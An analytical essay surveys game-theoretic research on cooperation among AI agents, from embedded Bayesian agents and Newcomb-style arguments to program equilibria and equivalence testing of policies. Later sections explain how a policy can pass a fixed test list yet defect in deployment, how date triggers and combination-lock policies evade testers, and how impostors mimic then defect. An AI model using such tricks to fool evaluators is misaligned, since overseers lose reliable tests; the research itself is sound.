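*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formalises similarity inference as an embedded Bayesian agent. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses about its surroundings and updates those probabilities as observations come in. An embedded agent's hypotheses, called "universes", describe the agent and its surroundings together, so each one assigns probabilities to what the agent will do as well as to what it will see. Because the agent is unsure which universe it lives in, it is also unsure which policy it is running.

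In each round it chooses an action as follows:

1. For each possible action, it supposes that it takes that action and shifts probability towards the universes in which it was likely to do so.
2. With these revised probabilities, it predicts what the opponent will do and what payoff will follow.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff, sees what the opponent did, and updates its beliefs on both players' actions.

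The link between the players comes from step 1. Within any one universe, neither player's action affects the other's in the same round. But the agent may give extra probability to universes in which the two policies are alike. If it then learns that it cooperates, it becomes more confident that the opponent does too. Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of this link by comparing the probability that a policy and its surroundings occur together with the product of their separate probabilities. If these two values are equal for every pair of policy and surroundings, the embedded agent acts exactly like an ordinary one.

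### How two copies come to cooperate

In one of their examples, two embedded agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but give no weight to later rounds, which rules out reciprocity. The agents are copies of each other but don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the opponent runs the same policy as itself. It assumes that otherwise the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same pool.

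Let *p* be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy, and let *c* be the probability that a policy from the pool would cooperate next, given the record so far. If the agent cooperates, a copy does too, so the agent expects its opponent to cooperate with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. If the agent defects, a copy also defects, so the probability is only (1 − *p*)*c*. Cooperating therefore raises the probability that the opponent cooperates by *p*. In the base game, this adds 3*p* to the agent's expected payoff, while the act of cooperating subtracts 1, so the agent cooperates once *p* exceeds one third. Kundu and colleagues have the same threshold for their fixed similarity score, but here the agent calculates *p* itself and revises it after every round.

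Suppose both players have defected in every round so far. If they are copies, only one policy from the pool has to fit this record. If they are independent, two policies have to fit it, which is less likely. When *m* is the probability that a single policy fits,

*p* = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*).

Each further round of matching actions tends to lower *m*, which raises *p*. For example, suppose 10% of the policies in the pool always defect and the rest are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The table shows what two copies then do in the base game.

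| Initial probability of facing a copy | What both agents do |
|---|---|
| 40% | Cooperate from the first round |
| 20% | Defect twice, then cooperate |
| 10% | Defect three times, then cooperate |
| 5% | Defect eight times, then cooperate |
| 4% | Always defect |

In the last row, constant defectors are common enough in the pool that two unrelated agents could easily defect against each other forever, so *p* never exceeds 30%.

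So the outcome depends on the probabilities the agents start with. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a high starting probability, arguing that a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity. That seems reasonable where many agents come from a few base models, but much less reasonable where a principal has chosen its agent to exploit others, since that principal has no reason to choose an agent that makes the world easier to describe.

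The guarantee on the agents' predictions also holds only if the true universe is on their list. That universe contains the agent and an opponent that is predicting the agent. Adding a missing policy to the list changes the agent's predictions, which may change its policy to one that is again missing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a list exists for which this process stops, but it belongs to an idealised predictor that no ordinary program can compute exactly.

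### The embedded equilibrium

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the Nash test holds the other player's policy fixed. An embedded equilibrium drops that assumption. All players share a probability distribution, called the dependency distribution, over the ways their policies might be related. A player's expectations must match what really happens for actions it sometimes takes, and they come from the dependency distribution for actions it never takes. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if every player does as well as it can according to these expectations.

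For two exact copies, the distribution gives almost all its probability to both cooperating, a little to both defecting, and none to one cooperating while the other defects. A player who considers defecting then expects its copy to defect as well, for a payoff of 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If the policies are unrelated under the distribution, the condition reduces to that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which mutual cooperation does not meet. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore an embedded equilibrium for some distribution, but the converse is false.

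The definition takes the dependency distribution as given, and two agents that always cooperate never test it. If one of them would have kept cooperating with a defector, the other never finds out.

There is also a subjective version, in which each agent may have its own beliefs as long as they fit what it observes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium in repeated games where they see each other's actions, provided their lists include the truth. If the agents also start with identical beliefs, their play approaches a shared embedded equilibrium.

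The guarantee rules out almost nothing once agents also have to learn the payoffs, because any set of policies that don't randomise is then a subjective equilibrium for suitably chosen beliefs. An agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic never changes, so it never discovers its mistake. Occasional experiments would correct the mistake, but random experiments can do the agent lasting harm.

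### Evidence from foundation models

Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI agents, resemble embedded agents in that they predict both actions and observations. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that foundation-model agents that plan optimally in stylised social dilemmas consistently converge to stable cooperation, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection. They attribute this to similarity inference.

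Stable cooperation alone wouldn't establish that explanation, because reciprocity can also produce it. Separating the two explanations requires agents that give no weight to later rounds, or partners that reciprocate but otherwise behave differently.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* covers 276 pairs of language models in eight games, some testing cooperation and others novelty. Pairs whose internal representations were more alike cooperated significantly more, even after the researchers accounted for differences in performance. The models may have inferred that they were alike, but shared habits could also explain the result without either model inferring anything about the other.

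Language models may also be bad at judging which agents resemble them. Kundu and colleagues found that models systematically rate themselves as highly similar to another model when they evaluate its written reasoning. An agent with this bias starts with *p* too high, and could cooperate with opponents that resemble it only in how they write.

### Is a copy's choice a reason to cooperate?

Similarity inference requires that an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. This is justified under evidential decision theory, where the best action is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, but not under causal decision theory, where only an action's effects matter.

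Philosophers mostly argue about this through Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would leave alone a thousand dollars lying in plain view, and has otherwise left the box empty. You get the box either way and must decide whether to take the thousand too. Steven Brams connected this puzzle with the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1975 by supposing that the prisoners can predict each other. Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, arguing that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other prisoner, who fills the predictor's role, leaves the thousand alone.

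With these sums, evidential reasoning favours leaving the thousand even if the prediction is barely better than chance, as long as the two choices match more than 50.05% of the time. In the base game, where defecting gains relatively more, they must match more than two thirds of the time. Near-copies easily reach that, so the dispute also applies to agents that aren't perfect duplicates.

The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy. If both players will choose alike, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for each. Douglas Hofstadter made a similar case to a wide readership in 1983, for players who are equally rational and know it. Two near-copies are less certain to choose alike, but cooperating is still better if they are similar enough.

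Leslie (1991) imagines a double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. He can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it guarantees results as well as true causation would. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal theory is right to treat an action as an intervention from outside when the agent is separate from the system it models. But when the agent is part of that system, they argue, cutting the link between its action and its copy's action discards accurate information.

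Lewis took the causal side, and called the selfish option "ratting" because he considered it rational. The copy's action depends on its weights and input, and this agent's choice affects neither. Whichever action the copy takes, defecting gives this agent a payoff 1 higher. An adviser who could see the copy's choice would recommend defection in both cases, and the agent knows this in advance. The two agents' actions are correlated because the agents have a common origin, not because one action affects the other. Similarly, two sisters may both be short-sighted because of the same genes, but surgery on one doesn't improve the other's sight.

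Defenders of causal reasoning can also argue that near-copies may differ in exactly the reasoning that determines their choice, so one may talk itself into defecting while the other does not. They can add that an agent that already knows which way it leans has all the evidence its leaning can give about the copy, so acting against that leaning provides no more. The embedded agent avoids this second objection only while it is unsure of its own policy. Once it is sure, what it expects after an action it never takes depends on how its beliefs are specified for that case.

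Evidential reasoners can reply that they get 3 against their copies, while causal reasoners get 1 against theirs. I think causal reasoners can sensibly answer by pointing to who is choosing.

A company that trains one model and deploys it on both sides causes both choices, so even under causal decision theory it should build a cooperator. This argument doesn't apply to two rival companies that each train their own agent.

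Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the people in the two puzzles know. One practical difference is that the player in Newcomb's problem is told that the predictor is reliable, whereas agents that meet in the world have to find out how alike they are.

An observer can't tell from the agents' behaviour which kind of reasoning they use. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that suspects its environment copies its actions. It comes to cooperate if its starting beliefs meet the same condition as the embedded agent's, but it does so because it wrongly thinks its cooperation causes the opponent to cooperate.

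### Reciprocity, and why learners miss it

Reciprocity doesn't depend on these philosophical arguments, because defecting now affects later rounds. Suppose both players use grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. In the base game, a player who defects gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile if the probability of another round is at least one third. An older Gemini model behaved much as this reasoning suggests. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes a tournament in which the model's cooperation rate fell to 2.2% when each round had a 75% chance of being the last.

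However, agents trained independently tend to fail to reach the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game. Each adjusts to the other's current behaviour, and the best response to an opponent that doesn't yet reciprocate is to defect.

Opponent shaping tries to fix this by having an agent take account of how its behaviour changes what the opponent learns. LOLA, the 2018 method that Hutter used, needed the opponent's parameters and an assumption about its learning rule, which was wrong whenever the opponent used LOLA too. Model-free opponent shaping, from 2022, does not need the parameters. It treats a long series of the opponent's adjustments as a single game, and the agent learns by trial and error how to steer them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied shaping to language models. Methods in this family still need one side to learn faster than the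 other, so somebody has to assign the roles.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do without assigned roles. The agents are small recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the game from round to round. During a game, an agent's weights stay the same, but it can learn quickly by using this memory to change its behaviour, which is called in-context learning. It also learns slowly between games, through changes to its weights.

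The agents played games of 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and the other player −1. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed opponents. Each fixed opponent had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An agent had to work out which kind of opponent it had from the opponent's moves alone.

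They tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards together, much like an embedded agent. Before each move, the network simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts towards the actions that do best. This method began with 200,000 practice games between random fixed opponents, followed by 30 training phases with 20,000 new games each.

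With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten runs from different random starting points. Two controls ended in mutual defection. In the first, the agents trained only against other learners. In the second, they trained against the mixed opponents but received a label at the start that either gave a fixed opponent's five probabilities or identified the opponent as a learner. This extra information prevented cooperation because an agent that knows whom it faces has no need to adapt during the game.

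Adapting matters because it exposes an agent to extortion. Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after a defection. With the payoffs above, an opponent that always cooperates averages 0.2 per round, and one that always defects gets 0. An opponent that adapts to increase its own payoff therefore cooperates, and the extorter then averages 1.4.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages:

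1. They trained an agent only against the fixed opponents. It learned to identify each one during the game and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, and took the larger share of the payoff.
3. They trained two such extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

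When two extorters of the 60% kind meet, each gives up 1 with every cooperative move and gets back 1.2 on average from the other, so both gain by cooperating more.

The effect was less reliable with A2C. In the third stage, A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. All the agents were small networks playing a single game. The researchers used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which works because networks of this size don't exploit the fixed ending. More capable agents could defect in round 100, and cooperation would then unravel back to the first round, as it does with a fixed limit on nested simulations.

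Reciprocity is enough to explain why agents using predictive policy improvement learned to cooperate in the mixed population. A2C agents learned to cooperate there too, and they don't use predictions of their own actions as evidence about other agents. So although predictive policy improvement is a practical approximation of the embedded Bayesian agent, its success doesn't necessarily support similarity inference.

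In some models of reciprocity, agents also infer their opponents' motives, which tit for tat does not do. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) propose one such agent, the "Bayesian Reciprocator", in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*. This agent also values other players' payoffs, so its cooperation doesn't show what purely self-interested agents would do.

### Strangers and impostors

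Neither mechanism protects an agent that meets a stranger only once. Reciprocity gives no reason to cooperate, because there is no later round to repay anything in. An embedded agent has only its starting beliefs. In the base game, it cooperates if it believes the chance that the stranger is a copy is more than one in three, and it may get 0 if the stranger turns out not to be one.

A long record doesn't protect the agent from an impostor either. An opponent can match the agent's moves round after round, which drives *p* towards 1, and then defect. When all rounds have equal stakes, the impostor gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 in every later round, because the agent now knows that it doesn't face a copy and defects from then on. But if one round has stakes a hundred times higher than the others, defecting in that round gains the impostor 100, which is worthwhile unless more than fifty ordinary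 rounds remain.

The impostor doesn't need to start out similar, because it can train for the purpose. In the second stage of the extortion experiment, the new A2C agent averaged about 1.25 per round against its frozen opponent, more than the 1 an agent gets from mutual cooperation. With those payoffs, the frozen agent can have averaged at most 0.5. A principal that can play enough practice games against a deployed agent could train an impostor in the same way.

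## The view that behavioural checks fail when deviations can be hidden

An impostor that cooperates in every ordinary round can be detected only when it defects, and by then it has its payoff. Sceptics about behavioural comparison think this problem is general. If a principal can change what its program does in the match without changing anything the other side observes beforehand, the other side has nothing to respond to, and the principal may as well defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect, giving conditions under which observing an opponent does not change which outcomes are stable.

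### What each program learns

Two principals each submit a program from a finite list that both know, which includes "always cooperate" and "always defect". Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. A rule fixed in advance, called a transparency map, assigns a belief to each submitted program.

Suppose there are four programs on the list and the opponent submits the third. Under full transparency, the belief assigns the third program a probability of 100%. If the map reveals nothing, each program gets 25% whatever the opponent submitted. Partial transparency lies between these extremes. For example, a map based on queries might assign 50% each to the third and fourth programs because they answered every query identically.

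The belief doesn't have to be accurate, which weakens programs that rely on proofs. DupocBot's proofs about the listed programs are still correct, but it may actually face a program that it hasn't proved would cooperate. This version of DupocBot can therefore lose to a defector, unlike the original.

### Deviations that leave no trace

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always find a suitable replacement for its program. More exactly, take any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive about the opponent, and any action the player might prefer to take. The list must then contain a replacement with two properties:

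- The opponent receives the same belief about the replacement as about the original.
- The replacement takes the preferred action when it receives the belief in question.

The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. ("Pure" means that nobody randomises.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

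1. Take any pure program equilibrium. Call the programs *p* and *q* and their actions *a* and *b*.
2. Let *x* be the first player's best action against *b* in the base game.
3. By assumption, there is a program *p′* that looks the same as *p* to the opponent and plays *x* on the belief it receives about *q*.
4. If the first player switches to *p′*, the program *q* receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
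5. The switch therefore changes only the first player's action, from *a* to *x*. In an equilibrium no switch pays, so *a* must already have been a best action against *b*.
6. The same argument for the second player shows that *b* is a best action against *a*. The two actions are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, the players can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always play their parts in it.

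In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails in every pure equilibrium even if only one player can hide its deviations. That player defects. The other player would get 0 by cooperating and can secure 1 with "always defect", so it defects too. A player therefore gains nothing by publishing its own code if its opponent can hide deviations.

Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1979. Under this principle, an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds information about the worker's actions beyond what the outcome already provides.

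A designer who wants to keep AI systems from covering up each other's misconduct can apply the theorem by giving each system an incentive to report the other and a way to do so without changing anything the other observes. There is then no pure equilibrium in which both keep quiet.

### Why a fixed list of tests fails

Black-box testing is the most important application. Suppose a third party tests each policy on a fixed list of inputs and shows the answers to the other side. A principal can alter a cooperative policy to defect on every input that isn't on the list. It still gives the same answers on the test, so the other side cooperates. If the match then uses an input from outside the list, the altered policy defects and gets 4. Both principals can do this, so cooperation collapses. Adding more tests doesn't help as long as the principals know them and the match still uses an input outside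 the list.

Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that they are being tested. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests remain informative about deployment only if they account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

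The argument fails if a policy can't distinguish the match from the tests. Suppose each policy sees only one word about its opponent, "pass" or "fail". Before the match, an examiner shows each policy the word "pass" and labels it "pass" if it cooperates and "fail" if it defects. A policy that cooperates on "pass" and defects on "fail" is labelled "pass", so two copies of it cooperate and get 3 each. A policy that would defect in this match would also defect in the test, because the input is the same. It would be labelled "fail", so its opponent would defect and it would get 1, which means a single test question is enough to make cooperation stable.

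Suppose the input in the match also includes the date, which the examiner leaves out of the test. A policy that cooperates when there is no date and defects when there is one passes the test and gets 4 in the match. The test is reliable only if it looks exactly like the match, however many questions the examiner asks. The nested simulations of Kovarik and colleagues depend on the same condition.

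### How far the theorem reaches

The definition of undetectable deviations is strict, because it requires a hidden replacement for every combination of program, belief and action, and the replacements for different actions must be different programs. If there are eight programs and two actions, and an observer can sort the programs into more than four groups, at least one program has no lookalike and the theorem no longer applies. This limit offers little protection against trained networks, since a principal can train as many lookalikes as it wants.

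The proof uses only a small part of the full definition, namely one program, one belief and one action for each player. A particular cooperative equilibrium therefore breaks if either program has a single lookalike that defects in that match.

A small example shows that the restriction to pure equilibria is a real gap. Suppose there are only four programs. Two are constant: "always cooperate" and "always defect". The other two are conditional: one cooperates only with conditional programs, and the other only with constant programs. Each program observes only whether its opponent is constant or conditional.

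Both players have undetectable deviations here. Whichever group the opponent's program belongs to, one program in each group cooperates with it and the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only pure outcome. But suppose each principal chooses at random, submitting the program that cooperates only with conditional programs with probability 1/3, the one that cooperates only with constant programs with probability 1/6, and "always defect" with probability 1/2. The table shows how each program does against such an opponent in the base game.

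| Program | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Chance that the program defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with conditional programs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Cooperates only with constant programs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| "Always defect" | 1/6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Always cooperate" | 1/6 | 0 | 0.5 |

No player can average more than 1.5, so this is an equilibrium, and each player cooperates a quarter of the time. The theorem doesn't rule out this equilibrium because a hidden replacement only has to work for one belief at a time. A principal that faces a random opponent doesn't know which belief its program will receive, and no conditional program defects on both beliefs.

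Letting agents randomise over policies doesn't restore cooperation when the only check is a fixed list of tests. If a policy is changed to defect on every input outside the list, it gains 1 whenever the original would have cooperated on such an input, whichever opponent it meets. If no listed input comes up in the match, there is no cooperation in any equilibrium, pure or mixed.

Observing an opponent only roughly can still support cooperation. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014), players observe only which class the opponent's rule belongs to, and there are fewer classes than rules. For every two-player game with finitely many actions, some arrangement of this kind has equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minimax payoff.

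### When a deviation sometimes shows

Most real deviations have some chance of being discovered, but discovery isn't certain. Economists studied such cases long before anyone applied the idea to AI systems. In many games, even a modest chance of discovery is enough for cooperation.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a larger amount *p*. Each firm must first discuss the decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes that a leak would make the other firm sue as well, it expects to gain *r* and lose *p*ε by suing, so it holds back if *p*ε is greater than *r*. In the base game, where a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other stops cooperating, the chance of a leak must be above one third to deter defection.

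Halpern and Pass call players "translucent" if each believes that the others might change their strategies in response to a change in its own. A strategy is minimax dominated if some other strategy does better in its worst case than this one does in its best case. Suppose each player is rational, believes that the others would remain rational even if it switched strategies, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. They prove that the strategies such players can use are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax dominated strategies.

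Cooperation in the base game survives because its best payoff, 3, is higher than defection's worst payoff, 1. But the result allows players to hold almost any belief about how others would react, so it shows only that cooperation can be rational. If players believe that nobody would react, as they would if they knew their deviation was undetectable, the standard theory applies and they defect.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. A player in the model assigns probability β to its partner cooperating and probability α to its partner noticing a planned defection. If cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, it is rational to cooperate exactly when αβ*b* is greater than *c*. In the base game, αβ must be above one third, so a player that is 80% confident of its partner's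 cooperation must think the partner would notice a defection at least 42% of the time.

In an anonymous experiment the partner can't notice anything. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring to such experiments beliefs from everyday life, where others can often detect their intentions, and they cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This may explain why people cooperate, but a principal that has hidden its program's defection has no reason to make the same mistake.

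Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, replace beliefs about detection with actual signals. Each player commits to a code of conduct, a plan for how everyone should act on the signals they receive. A player then sees an alarm with probability *q* if the two codes differ, and a false alarm with probability *p* if they are the same. Under the cooperative code, a player cooperates unless they see an alarm.

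In the base game, two players who follow this code average 3 − 2*p* each. A player who switches to always defecting averages 4 − 3*q*. The code is therefore an equilibrium if *q* is at least 1/3 + 2*p*/3. Without false alarms, the signal has to detect at least a third of deviations, and with a false alarm rate of 10% it has to detect at least 40%. If a deviation is undetectable, *q* equals *p*, so the condition fails at every false alarm rate below 100%.

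Repetition makes a weak signal much more useful. Suppose there are no false alarms and the match lasts *T* ≥ 2 rounds. The code plays grim trigger if there is no alarm and always defects if there is one. The most tempting deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 1 if the signal misses it, but if the signal detects it, the opponent defects from the start. In the base game, the deviation has no expected gain if the probability of detection, *q*, is at least 1/(2*T* + 2), which is about 4.5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

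Block and Levine extend this to repeated games in which players see each other's past actions only through private, noisy signals. Simple strategies in such games often leave each player a small gain from deviating. If there is a fixed chance, however small, of detecting a deviation from the code, a mild punishment can outweigh this gain when players are patient enough.

Larger groups can share the work of detection. In *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* (Block and Levine, 2016), only some players can see whether a given player has broken the code, but everyone can make public announcements. At least two others must observe each player, because a deviator with only one observer could accuse that observer, and the rest wouldn't know which of the two to punish. This version assumes that observers detect every deviation and never raise a false alarm.

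These arrangements depend on commitment to the response. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's move removes the benefit of moving first. In a pure equilibrium, the second player already knows which move to expect, so it attributes any surprising observation to noise and doesn't respond. The first player then has no reason to stick to its move.

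Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on considering only pure equilibria. When the noise is small, the game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome without noise. But Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes and found that they often led to the equilibrium in which the first mover has no advantage.

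A code of conduct avoids this problem by requiring punishment after every alarm, even though all alarms are false when everyone follows the code. A submitted program can avoid it the same way, as long as its principal can't replace it after seeing the signal.

### Eight programs and a blurred signal

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues also belong to this middle ground. In them, cooperation appeared abruptly as the signal improved. The eight programs were the two constant programs, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that react mainly to how the opponent treats the constant programs.

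The beliefs are based on distances between programs. For behavioural signals, the distance is the number of opponents that two programs treat differently. For textual signals, it is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger of the two. A belief puts the most weight on the program the opponent submitted and less on programs further away. A single setting controls how steeply the weights fall with distance.

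The transparency scale measures how well such a belief narrows down the opponent. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty. Transparency is the fraction of this uncertainty that one random draw from the belief removes on average. At a transparency of 0.48, the draw removes 1.44 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium for each level of caution. Caution is the total probability of suitable opponents that a program requires.

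| Caution | Behavioural signal | Textual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation required less transparency with textual signals when caution was low, but less with behavioural signals when caution was 0.8 or 0.9. Above the transparency threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled among four programs and cooperated about 20% of the time.

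The jump at a caution of 0.5 comes from the programs' all-or-nothing rule. DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs: itself, "always cooperate" and a version of tit for tat. With no information, these three have a total probability of 3/8, so DupocBot defects. As a behavioural signal about another DupocBot gets sharper, the total rises smoothly until it reaches one half at a transparency of just under 0.14, where both copies switch from defection to cooperation.

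The programs fail to cooperate at low transparency because of how they use their beliefs. The collapse theorem doesn't explain these thresholds, because the players have undetectable deviations only when transparency is exactly zero. No two of the eight programs act alike against all opponents, so at any transparency above zero the belief gives the highest probability to the true opponent, and a program that picked the most likely entry would identify its opponent every time.

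All these thresholds depend on the assumption that DupocBot finds no proof in its two unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, programs with high caution can also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, but not in the ranges just above them, so more information would sometimes end cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency helps in general.

Results from eight toy programs also provide little evidence about neural networks, mainly because principals in the experiment could not submit any other program. Suppose a principal submits an unlisted program that defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program. (Duclaux and colleagues tried such a program under full transparency but left it out of this experiment.) It differs from "always cooperate" against only one of the eight opponents, and from every other listed program against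 at least three. A behavioural signal that can identify only listed programs would therefore favour "always cooperate", and more strongly as the signal became sharper. Once the signal was sharp enough, DupocBot would cooperate and the unlisted program would defect. A principal that trains a network can aim for this kind of near match.

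## How far equivalence of behaviour can be tested

A close imitation of a policy is useful to a defector only if nobody can tell it from the original. The ability to tell them apart depends on the kind of policy and on who chooses the inputs. A tester who knows how much the policy can remember can identify tit for tat with certainty in three short matches. For some large networks, no feasible number of tests would reveal the difference between the imitation and the original.

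### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no algorithm can decide for every program whether it acts exactly like "always cooperate".

No algorithm can decide whether any two programs always behave the same way, even if every program is guaranteed to halt. For any computation M, such as a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, we can write a policy that receives a whole number *n*, runs M for *n* steps, defects if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperates. This policy always halts, and it acts like "always cooperate" exactly when M never stops. An algorithm that could compare the two policies for every M would therefore decide which computations stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

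Testing can still reveal a difference, because a tester who tries *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually reach an input on which the policies disagree, if one exists. The tester will never finish if the policies agree on every input.

The theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. Someone can still prove that an added comment changes nothing, or find a method that works for a limited class of programs. The theorem also doesn't apply when the number of possible inputs is finite and the policies always halt, because a tester can try every input. For example, a policy in the difference game receives a single number. If that number has 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can run through a small network in hours. But the networks trained for *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* took eleven numbers, which at 32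 bits each makes about 10 to the power of 106 inputs. That is too many to test, even though the problem is decidable.

### Machines with few states

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and each input moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one. Tit for tat has two states, cooperate and defect, and the opponent's last move determines which comes next.

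Suppose a tester has a sealed box that might contain tit for tat. The tester can restart the box and knows that it has at most two states. Three matches settle the question:

1. The tester cooperates once. The box should cooperate in the first round and again in the second.
2. After a restart, the tester defects and then cooperates. The box should cooperate, defect, and cooperate.
3. After another restart, the tester defects twice. The box should cooperate, defect, and defect.

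A box that passes has one cooperating state and one defecting state, and the tester has seen where each state leads after each move. The box will therefore act like tit for tat in every match, however long.

The test depends on knowing that the policy has only two states. A policy with just one more state, which forgives a single defection but never two in a row, also passes all three matches.

Chow (1978) and Vasilevskii turned this reasoning into a general recipe, the W-method. Each test consists of moves that bring the machine to a chosen state, then arbitrary moves up to a certain number, then moves that tell the states apart. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that a box that passes all the tests and has no more states than the reference machine must give the same outputs as that machine on all the infinitely many inputs.

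The number of tests depends on how many extra states the box might have. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a limit proportional to *n*²*k*^(*e*+1), where *n* is the number of states in the reference machine, *k* the number of possible inputs and *e* the number of extra states. The table applies this expression to tit for tat, where *n* and *k* are both 2.

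| Extra states the box might have | Order of the number of tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 8.4 million |
| 100 | 10 to the power of 31 |

Edward Moore had already described the machines responsible for this growth in 1956. They are combination locks, which act normally until they receive one particular sequence of inputs. For example, a policy might cooperate in every round unless the opponent's first 20 moves match a stored combination, and then defect forever. A tester may have to try all 1,048,576 possible combinations, although the policy needs only 22 states and a few lines of code.

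*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that testers of a black box usually have no sensible way to put a small upper bound on its number of states. This is true of a language model, whose state includes all the text it has received. The paper proposes assuming instead that every state lies within a few moves of one the tester already knows how to reach. Under this assumption, two standard methods give guarantees for much larger machines. But a combination lock violates the assumption by design, because its defecting state is 20 moves from the start.

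### Proving that two networks agree

Someone who has the weights of both networks can try to prove that they agree. Agreement commonly means either that the networks' numerical outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, or that both networks always give their highest score to the same option.

Two networks can count as equivalent if their outputs are numerically close, or if they rank the same output highest. For a policy, the second definition matters more. Suppose one network scores cooperation at 0.51 and defection at 0.49, and the other reverses these scores. Each score differs by only 0.02, but one network cooperates and the other defects. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports real pairs of networks that are equivalent under the first definition but not the second.

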